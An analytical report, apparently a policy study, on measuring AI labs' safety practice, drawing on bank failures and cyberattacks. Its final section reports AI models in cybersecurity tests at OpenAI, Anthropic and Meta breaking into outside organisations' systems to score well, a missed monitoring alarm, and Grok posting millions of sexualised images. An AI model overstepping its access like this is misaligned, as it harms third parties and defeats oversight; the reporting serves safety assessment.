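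On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability. The Emirati company G42, for instance, scored 90 percent for its commitment to external audits. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders could copy, but they may also find it easy to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is another reason to check G42's scores carefully.

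The ceiling also has a statistical weakness. It uses the highest of 12 scores on each criterion, so it tends to pick up errors in a firm's favour. Adding firms to the sample can raise the ceiling but not lower it, so a higher ceiling next year might mean only that SaferAI had graded more frameworks.

### How the measurements can mislead

Studies rank the same firms differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21 percent) just above Google DeepMind (20 percent), whereas the Safety Index has Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 to Meta's 1.32. Meta's framework explains in more detail how its models could lead to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index also counts research, testing and other conduct, where Google DeepMind does better.

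A one-point difference in SaferAI's scores should not carry much weight. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a firm could gain more than a point by moving from 25 to 50 percent on three of them. The two studies rank the other three firms that both cover in the same order, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. This agreement counts for less because the studies are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain of the Index.

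xAI is the clearest case of a gap between a framework and conduct. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results and limitations, although it had committed to sharing such results. Grok 4's abilities in cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

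The final version was weaker in other ways. In February xAI had committed to letting outside experts try to break its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give approved outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Even so, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 percent for its commitment to publish risk assessments, the joint highest score on that criterion. They graded the text and said the score might not match conduct. An assessor who used that score as a measure of practice would have counted xAI among the industry's leaders on disclosure.

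A lab may also do more than it publishes, so an assessor should pair each promise with some evidence of what the firm did. For a promise to publish test results, that evidence could be the share of the firm's major releases that came with a model card on the day of release.

Some samples leave out the firms that matter most for studying the floor. Stelling and colleagues could grade only companies that had published a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 but not published it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Including these eight firms with scores of zero would lower the median from 18 percent to 10.5 percent across all 20 firms, and the floor from 8 percent to zero. SaferAI's sample omits four of the five lowest-scoring firms in the Summer 2026 Safety Index.

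Scoring a firm zero for not publishing a safety framework is fair, but that score would underestimate its safety practice. The Safety Index reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, partly because both have dedicated safety teams. Chinese firms also face binding rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, so they may have less reason to publish voluntary policies. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer.

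Wan and colleagues dealt with silent firms differently. They asked 23 companies to report on their own transparency, and only seven did. The researchers then wrote reports for six others they considered too important to leave out, including xAI and DeepSeek. This kept the weaker firms in the sample, but it meant comparing reports written by companies with reports written by the researchers.

The organisation that measures practice may also have an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and it describes the Index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A careful firm could do poorly on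 both indicators because it disagrees with the call and is too busy to answer the survey.

Both indicators are in the information sharing domain, so a rough check is to leave that domain out. If the letter grades for the other five domains are converted to numbers and averaged, the nine firms stay in the same order, except that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, which had led it by only 0.01. The institute's views might still influence which other indicators it chooses and whom it invites to grade, but these two indicators do not explain why some firms score far below others.

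### Whether the floor has risen

To find out whether the weakest firms have improved, an assessor has to compare the same firms on the same indicators. Otherwise, a change in the sample can look like a change in practice. This effect can be large, as the Safety Index shows.

| | Winter 2025, eight firms | Summer 2026, same eight firms | Summer 2026, all nine firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
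| Median | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Floor | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Range | 1.69 | 2.19 | 2.33 |

The published median fell from 1.15 to 0.88 between the two editions. More than four fifths of that fall comes from adding Mistral, which lowered the median from 1.10 to 0.88 and reflects no change in any firm's practice. Among the eight firms in both editions, the median hardly moved.

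The fall in the lowest score is harder to dismiss. Among the same eight firms, the lowest score halved, from Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 to DeepSeek's 0.47. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, while the top three firms' scores barely moved, even though reviewers criticised those firms for weakening their pledges to pause development. The ranking alone would have shown that xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, but not that the gap between the top and bottom firms had widened.

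An assessor should check whether new indicators explain the lower scores of xAI and DeepSeek before concluding that the companies became less careful. The institute added two indicators, on military use and on companies' responses to serious incidents, to the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Judging by the letter grades, that domain can account for at most about 0.12 of xAI's 0.52-point fall and 0.17 of DeepSeek's 0.55. Most of the decline was in domains whose indicators did not change.

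The evidence and the reviewers also changed between editions. xAI answered the survey for the Winter 2025 edition but not the next one, so reviewers had less information about it the second time. Meta answered only the later survey, and its score rose. DeepSeek answered neither, so a change in survey participation can't explain why its score fell. Six reviewers graded both editions, two graded only the first, and one graded only the second. Recalculating the scores from the six returning reviewers' grades would show how much the change in panel affected the results, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

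Letter grades are a poor guide to change over time. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary. xAI got an F for current harms both times, so the letters could not show whether it had improved or got worse within that band.

### The fall in transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better test of these problems because it has three editions. It scores developers of general-purpose AI models out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models, risks and users. A firm can be open about weak safeguards, so a high score does not mean it is safe, but outsiders need disclosure to judge almost everything else.

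*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies' average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The 100 indicators stayed the same, but in 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked the companies to send reports. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public did learn more, but largely because the researchers had asked, so the rise is weak evidence that the firms had changed how they worked. The gains were also very uneven, with 50 points for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and one for OpenAI.

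The average score fell from 58 to 40.7 in 2025. Readers can use the published scores to separate the effect of the sample from the change at individual firms.

| Group of firms | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 2024, all 14 firms | 58 |
| 2024, the nine firms that are also in the 2025 edition | 55.3 |
| 2025, the same nine firms | 49.2 |
| 2025, all 13 firms | 40.7 |

About 11 of the 17 points come from changes in the sample. Five firms that had scored around 63 on average left, and four that averaged 21.5 joined: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Only about six points come from lower scores at the nine firms in both editions. (Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores each for Anthropic and Meta. These figures use 46 and 31, which match the published average.)

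Even those six points are partly due to a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025. Reports by the researchers scored about half as much as reports by companies, partly because a company can reveal things that nobody outside could find. Firms that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. On six indicators where the evidence has to be public, the firms that declined averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the firms that wrote their own.

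Without Anthropic and Mistral, the average score for the remaining seven firms fell only from 56 to 54, but the spread of their scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The median of the seven fell from 56 to 41, and the lowest score fell from 41 to 31.

The indicators had changed as well. Only nine of the 100 were the same as in 2024, and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues had deliberately made some of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A firm that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

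Comparing one company's answers to the same question across years gives the most reliable evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Mistral's main model in 2024 had open weights, but its main model in 2025 did not. Some companies did become less open, but the 17-point fall in the average greatly overstates how much the same firms changed.

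## How much weak firms have cost banking and cybersecurity

Frontier AI is too young an industry for anyone to trace many losses to particular labs. Banking and cybersecurity have a much longer record, and some of their failures are documented well enough to show whether the damage began at the weakest firms, at typical ones or at firms that many others relied on.

### How examiners rate banks

US bank examiners can see inside the firms they assess, unlike the outsiders who grade AI labs. Under the CAMELS system, they rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each bank also gets a composite rating, which the management component has influenced most, particularly in recent years, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Management is the component closest to safety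 practice, unlike earnings, which are an outcome.

Each bank's ratings are confidential, but regulators publish totals. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, keeps a list of problem banks, those with a composite rating of 4 or 5. The FDIC (2026) counted 54 in the first quarter of 2026, or 1.3 percent of all banks, within the 1 to 2 percent it considers normal outside a crisis. The list shrank to 47 of 4,238 banks in the second quarter (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) and to 39 of 4,205, or 0.9 percent, in the third (EconoTimes, 2026).

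The typical bank does well on these measures. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes most banking organisations with assets under $100 billion as satisfactory at the end of 2025, with the less-than-satisfactory share still falling. The Federal Reserve's *Banking System Conditions* reports that over 99 percent of banks were well capitalised. The median bank therefore looks adequate, with a small group of laggards below it, whereas the median AI lab in the Safety Index got a D-.

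Counting banks gives a poor idea of exposure, however, because a few of them hold most of the assets. These are the Federal Reserve's figures for the organisations it supervised at the end of 2025, leaving out five owned by insurers and commercial companies:

| Group | Number | Total assets ($ trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community banks (under $10 billion) | 3,316 | 3.1 |
| Regional and smaller foreign banks | 238 | 4.4 |
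| Other large banks ($100 billion or more) | 33 | 9.7 |
| Global systemically important banks | 8 | 16.7 |

The median bank is a community bank, but the 3,316 community banks together hold only about 9 percent of bank assets, while eight banks hold almost half.

Ratings of the large banks are also less reassuring. According to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, the Federal Reserve considered about 80 percent of them well managed in early 2026, up from around 60 percent in 2025 and under 40 percent in 2024. The most recent rise comes largely from a new definition, which took effect on 16 January 2026. Previously, a large bank had to be satisfactory on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls to count as well managed. Now it can be deficient on one of the three, if the deficiency is at the milder of two levels. At the more serious level, Deficient-2,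 the Federal Reserve still presumes that it will take formal enforcement action, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers*.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, was about the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States when it failed on 10 March 2023. In a review of its own supervision of the bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) listed the failure of the bank's board and managers to manage its risks first among the causes. It also blamed its supervisors, who did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and did not do enough about the problems they found.

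The bank's parent had tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of these deposits into long-term government and mortgage bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because new ones paid more. By the end of the year, the bank had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its reported capital.

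The bank's safety practice was clearly weak. It had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk, and in April 2022 it dealt with one breach by changing its model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. It had no chief risk officer for much of that year. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers.

Examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory overall until August 2022, when they lowered its management and composite ratings to 3. They still rated it satisfactory on sensitivity to market risk, and it failed before they could complete a planned downgrade. A bank rated 3 doesn't go on the problem list. At the end of 2022, that list held 39 banks with combined assets of $47.5 billion, less than a quarter of Silicon Valley Bank's. The parent company's only deficient rating was for governance and controls, at the milder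 level, so the company would have counted as well managed under the 2026 definition.

The review compared the bank's parent with other large banking organisations at the end of 2022:

| Measure | Silicon Valley Bank's parent | Other large banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Main capital ratio | 12% | 10% |

Judged by capital alone, the bank would have looked slightly safer than its peers. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) estimated what the assets of about 4,800 US banks were worth at current market prices, rather than relying on reported values. They found that the average bank's assets had fallen in value by 10 percent, and that the worst-hit 5 percent of banks had lost 20 percent or more.

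Silicon Valley Bank had large unrecognised losses, but 10 percent of banks, or roughly 480, had larger ones, and 10 percent had less capital. It stood out for its reliance on deposits above the insurance limit. Only 1 percent of banks funded a larger share of their assets this way.

Two invented banks show why the share of uninsured deposits mattered so much. Each owes depositors $90 million and has assets that cost $100 million but would now sell for $85 million, so each would be $5 million short if everyone wanted their money back. At the first bank, $80 million of the deposits are uninsured. Those depositors know that the last to withdraw may lose money, so a rumour can empty the bank in a day. At the second, only $10 million are uninsured. The insured depositors have little reason to leave, and the bank may survive for years because it pays them little interest.

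On 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days in 2008.

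In May 2026, US regulators proposed to stop giving management special weight in a bank's composite rating. They would generally rate management 3 or worse only when poor practice creates a material financial risk. They argue that too much attention to procedures can hide such risks. Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this, since examiners had rated its interest-rate risk satisfactory, but management was also the first component they downgraded. In the proposal, published in the Federal Register, the regulators acknowledge research showing that the current ratings predict failure better than balance-sheet figures alone.

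### How the run spread

Silicon Valley Bank's failure hurt other banks by leading their depositors to check for similar losses and uninsured deposits, not through money it owed those banks. Signature Bank, where about 90 percent of deposits were uninsured, failed two days later, and First Republic, where about two thirds were uninsured, failed on 1 May.

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 that suffered a run in March 2023. Large depositors drove the runs. Banks with weak finances were more likely to suffer one, but many equally weak banks did not, and publicly traded banks suffered runs disproportionately often. A bank's own weakness therefore explains only part of what happened to it, because depositors also acted on what they expected other depositors to do.

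Jiang and colleagues estimated that if half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn their money, almost 190 banks would have been left with assets worth less, at market prices, than their insured deposits. That would have put up to $300 billion of insured deposits at risk. No run on that scale had happened when the government intervened on 12 March. It guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve began lending against bonds at their face value. Nobody knows how many banks would have failed without this help.

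The same exposure has since grown again. EconoTimes reports that banks' unrealised losses on securities rose from $326.7 billion in June 2026 to $486 billion in September, while the problem list shrank from 47 banks to 39. The number of laggards can fall while a risk shared by most of the industry grows.

### What the smallest laggards cost

Fifteen US banks failed between October 2020 and July 2026, according to American Banker's *15 most recent bank failures* (2026). The FDIC first estimated that the three large failures of spring 2023 cost its insurance fund about $35 billion, including $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank. A typical small failure costs far less. In *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*, Sanneh (2026) reports an expected cost of $5.5 million for Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, which failed in August 2026.

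Practice at Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas was, if anything, worse. In 2023 its chief executive wired about $47 million of the bank's money to cryptocurrency scammers, and employees processed the transfers despite the bank's own limits. The bank, which had about $139 million in assets, failed that July at an estimated cost of $54 million to the deposit insurance fund. Another bank reopened its branches the next business day. There was no wider run, and depositors elsewhere had no reason to think their own bank's chief executive was doing the same thing.

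### Basic protections against cyberattack

Nobody inspects ordinary companies' computer security as closely as examiners inspect banks, so the best figures come from surveys. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024* asked businesses about basic precautions. Medium businesses have 50 to 249 employees and large ones have 250 or more. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, so the first column mainly describes very small firms.

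| Precaution | All businesses | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessed cyber risks in the past year | 31% | 63% | 72% |
| Used security monitoring tools | 33% | 63% | 71% |
| Had a formal plan for responding to incidents | 22% | 55% | 73% |
| Reviewed risks from immediate suppliers | 11% | 28% | 48% |

Over half of large businesses did not check their direct suppliers, a serious gap given how some of the worst attacks have spread.

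Security can also get worse at weaker firms while it holds steady at stronger ones. The 2023 edition found that the share of businesses with a policy of installing security updates within 14 days had fallen from 43 to 31 percent in two years, and that the use of firewalls and password policies had fallen too. Very small firms accounted for most of the decline, while large businesses' practices had not changed. Some of these measures recovered in 2024, and the 2025 edition found that the share of small businesses assessing their risks had risen from 41 to 48 percent in a year.

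In the third volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute (2019) found that firms of all sizes patched, or installed updates to fix, about one in ten of their open flaws each month. Large firms have more staff but also far more machines. Across all firms, it took about 100 days to fix half of the flaws. The firms in this study paid for a service that tracks their flaws, so it probably leaves out the most careless ones.

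The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) estimated that the chance of a significant cyber incident had roughly doubled since 2008 at firms with revenue under $100 million and fallen by about a third at firms with revenue over $100 billion. The 2020 edition estimated that a typical incident would cost a business with revenue of $100,000 about a quarter of that revenue, but would cost the largest companies a negligible share of theirs.

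Most of the losses fall on the weak firm itself. In the 2024 UK survey, the most disruptive breach of the year cost the average affected business about £1,200, and the average medium or large one about £10,800. Small firms are less likely to detect an attack, so their losses are probably understated. Even so, a single weak firm seldom causes a loss that anyone outside it would notice.

### The security poverty line

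Wendy Nather, then an analyst at the research company 451 Research, introduced the term "security poverty line" in 2011 for the level of resources below which an organisation cannot protect itself effectively. These resources include more than money. An organisation may have the budget for a security product but nobody who knows how to run it, or it may have a skilled employee but depend on old software that will not work with the latest updates. Nather also includes influence, since a large bank can press a supplier to fix a flaw while a dentist's office has to wait.

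In Varian's model of shared systems, a party makes little effort either because effort costs it a lot or because it has little to lose. The firms Nather describes have the first problem. Warning them about the danger, or fining them after a breach, does little if they can't afford the work or find someone to do it. Shared services and software that is secure by default would help them more.

A firm below the security poverty line can endanger other firms when it has access to their networks. In 2013, criminals stole login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and used them to enter the network of Target, a large American retailer. They took data on 40 million payment cards. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the contractor relied mainly on a free malware scanner not meant for business use. But Target had also missed several automated warnings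 and had not properly separated its payment systems from the rest of its network, according to a Senate committee's 2014 staff report.

### Change Healthcare

The company hit by the most disruptive cyberattack on American health care was not short of money. Change Healthcare, which processes about 15 billion payment and insurance claim transactions a year for hospitals, doctors and pharmacies, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which had revenue of $372 billion in 2023. On 12 February 2024, attackers used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that company policy required multi-factor authentication on such systems. The attackers spent nine days inside the network before encrypting its systems.

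UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, but the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024. Hospitals, doctors and patients bore much of the damage. Of the nearly 1,000 hospitals that the American Hospital Association surveyed that March, 94 percent reported financial harm and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 55 percent of responding doctors' practices had used personal funds to cover expenses. The attackers also obtained data on about 193 million people.

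Even a hospital with excellent security could not get paid. The missing protection was two-factor authentication. Only about four in ten UK businesses said in 2025 that they used it at all, so a firm without it on one portal would hardly have stood out as a laggard. The same lapse at a firm with few customers would probably have attracted no national attention.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 began at a small Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses relied on to file taxes in Ukraine. Hackers from Russian military intelligence took over the company's update system and sent out destructive software disguised as an update. The head of Ukraine's cyber police said the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security.

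Once inside a firm, NotPetya spread in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, so it could enter any machine without the update. It also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, including fully updated ones. A multinational could therefore lose computers around the world because of one office in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

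In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) compared uninfected customers of companies hit by NotPetya with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped infection. The customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the $1.8 billion that the directly infected firms reported. Losses were larger for customers with fewer alternative suppliers. Cash reserves and bank credit helped customers get through the disruption, and many later replaced their infected suppliers.

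The comparison cannot completely separate NotPetya's effects from those of other things that affected the same customers in that period. But losses were larger where suppliers were harder to replace, as one would expect if the supply disruption caused them.

Other attacks that reached several firms provide similar evidence. *Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 2021) studied 897 incidents since 2008 in which the damage spread beyond the first victim. The median one cost ten times as much as an ordinary incident at a single firm. The true ratio may be lower, because large incidents get more publicity and investigators are more likely to discover their other victims.

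### A simulated attack on a major bank

No cyberattack has yet disabled a major US bank's payments for a full day. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) uses real payment records to estimate what would happen in such an attack. In the model, the attacked bank can receive payments but cannot send any, so money builds up at that bank while others run short. A bank counts as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fall far below their usual level.

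An attack on any of the five most active banks would impair an average of 38 percent of the rest of the network, measured by assets. The damage grows if other banks notice the problem and hold back their own payments. Although this is a sensible way for each bank to protect itself, together they could stop payments worth more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output.

Eisenbach and colleagues also worked backwards from a large disruption in the model and found that problems starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could cause one if enough of those banks failed at once. Attackers could cause such failures through a service provider that many small banks use. An examiner checking the banks one at a time might find little wrong with any of them, because the weakness would be at the provider.

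The model assumes that the attack has already succeeded, so it shows how much damage a failure at each bank could do but not how likely the failure is, and an assessor needs to know both. Suppose one firm has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure that would harm 10 other firms, while another has a 1 percent chance of one that would harm 1,000. The expected number of firms harmed is 1 for the first firm and 10 for the second, so the second deserves more attention even though its safety practice is better.

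### Whether weak practice was enough

The large losses came from firms that many others depended on, such as Change Healthcare, or whose failure exposed a problem that others shared, such as Silicon Valley Bank. Heartland and the least protected British businesses mainly harmed themselves and their insurers. This record does not fit a simple version of the weakest-link claim, in which total damage depends on the least careful firm. If that were true, Heartland would have been a national crisis, and the least protected British businesses would be causing most of the country's cyber losses.

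Weak practice still mattered at those firms. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped the attackers who used stolen login details at Change Healthcare, and Silicon Valley Bank could have bought protection against rising interest rates. M.E.Doc comes closest to the weakest-link story, since a small, careless company caused billions of dollars of damage. But its customers had given its updates free access to their networks, so it was highly connected despite its size, and its revenue or market share would have badly understated its exposure.

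A connected firm can also do great damage without being a laggard. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a leading security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had made a serious mistake in testing, but it would probably not have ranked near the bottom among firms for general security practice.

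These cases are famous because the damage was large. They leave out the connected firms whose weak practice never led to a disaster, so an assessor cannot use them to estimate how much weak practice raises the chance of one. They are better evidence of what happens after a failure, when the damage seems to depend more on how many others rely on the firm and how easily it can be replaced than on how careless it was.

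### Which comparisons with AI labs hold

The comparison with Change Healthcare holds fairly well for businesses that build their products on a lab's model. If an attacker tampers with the model, or a faulty update makes it unreliable, all the customers have the problem at once, however careful they are. The NotPetya study suggests that an assessor should ask how quickly customers could move to another lab. A firm that uses a model to draft emails could probably switch in a day, while one that has built and tested a medical product around a model might need months.

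Silicon Valley Bank is a good comparison for weaknesses that labs share. If one method of getting around safeguards works on several labs' models, attackers who learn of it at one lab have reason to try it at the others, much as depositors who saw one bank's losses had reason to check their own banks. The comparison is weaker for the speed of the run, because uninsured depositors hurried when those who left last stood to lose their money, and a lab's customers usually have no such reason to rush.

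Nather's security poverty line explains little about the richest labs, which can afford basic protections. UnitedHealth, a wealthy company that did not apply its own policy everywhere, is a closer match. The poverty line may apply better to open-weight developers with only a few staff.

The comparison does not hold for deliberate misuse. Damage from Change Healthcare reached organisations that did business with it, so a firm with no dependants could do little harm to others. An AI model can help someone attack people who have no connection to the lab that made it. A lab with hardly any customers could cause great harm if its model is capable enough and its safeguards are weak. Counting dependants works well for banks and suppliers, but it would miss such a lab.

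The tool NotPetya used to exploit a Windows flaw came from the US National Security Agency, one of the most capable organisations in the field. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool in April 2017. The agency did not supply software to Maersk or its customers, but its failure to keep the tool secret helped the attackers reach them.

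## Which AI harms come from weak labs and which from strong ones

There have now been enough incidents at AI labs to compare which labs a few kinds of harm came from. Models from the two highest-ranked labs in the Safety Index broke into other organisations' systems during tests, while a lab near the bottom produced millions of sexualised images of women.

### Accidents at highly capable labs

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this while running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to do well on the test, and they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data in the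 process. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

OpenAI came second in the Safety Index that month, so this accident did not come from a laggard. The accident required a very capable model. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 700 participating AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. A much weaker model in an equally careless test would probably have failed the test and harmed nobody.

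Better practice could still have stopped the attack or shortened it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an OpenAI team had seen models breaking the test's rules. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company. OpenAI ranked second in the Index with a C, so a lab can be well ahead of most competitors and still monitor its tests poorly.

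The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Meta then confirmed a similar intrusion by one of its models.

Anthropic's cases suggest that less capable models can also be dangerous in this way. Its models used basic, well-known techniques, which weaker labs' models could probably use too. The newest of the three models stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges, but a more capable model may sometimes be safer. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its own models' abilities soon. If they do, this kind of accident may become more common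 at labs with worse safety practice.

Accidents like these nearly follow the total-effort rule, except that the most capable labs count for more because their models could do more damage. But the labs' chances of an accident are not independent. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's incident involved an outside testing company, Irregular, which was also Anthropic's partner in its three cases.

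Suppose three labs each have a 10 percent chance of an accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, there is a 27 percent chance of at least one accident and a 0.1 percent chance that all three labs have one. If the whole risk comes from a contractor they share, both figures are 10 percent. Sharing a contractor makes a year without accidents more likely, but also makes it far more likely that all three labs have an accident in the same year. In that case, inspecting the contractor could do as much good as inspecting all three labs.

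### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photos of real women and children to make them sexual, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimate that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

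The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and put the share at 65 percent, or about three million. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. It estimated that more than 23,000 images showed children, but that estimate rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move it by about 20 percent either way. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed another 20,000 or so images and found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of them. The three groups used different definitions and slightly different dates, so their results should differ somewhat.

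Other labs' products did better on the same requests. After X announced restrictions, Reuters tested whether Grok would still sexualise photos of people who had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it did so for 29 of 43 prompts in the second round, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every time. However, *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes users of both companies' chatbots making sexualised images from photos of clothed women and swapping tips.

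The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) found that the companies had launched the image tool without properly assessing its risks or building strong safeguards. In its assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. The companies began their crisis response on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions. They disputed the commissioner's conclusions and argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. X said that its measures had cut violations by about half, but the commissioner could not tell how many there had been before.

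Other regulators have taken longer. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) in January. The investigation was still open in October, with no finding on illegal content. The European Commission also opened an investigation in January.

An assessor relying on overall Safety Index scores would not have predicted this. In the Winter 2025 edition, published a few weeks before the images spread, xAI scored slightly above the median overall but received an F for current harms.

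The number of such images rose sharply when Grok began producing them, although people could already make them with other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that schools have reported students using "nudify" apps on classmates. On an average day of the surge, Grok posted more sexualised images than the 43,000 videos that one of the largest sexual deepfake forums hosted at its peak in 2023. This does not fit the weakest-link rule, under which one more careless tool would have added little harm because anyone who wanted these images could already get them.

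Grok differed in being easy to use and in posting its images where many people would see them. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had about 1.3 million daily users in Canada, while X had reported 8.8 million, so the lab's user numbers greatly understated its exposure. The total-effort rule, with each firm weighted by use, fits this case much better. Grok had a high harm rate and was heavily used, and limiting the feature to paying users on 8 January cut the number of images substantially.

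### Self-harm and the most widely used chatbots

Families have sued several companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, four of them over suicides. Even a successful lawsuit would not show whether chatbots increase the number of suicides overall.

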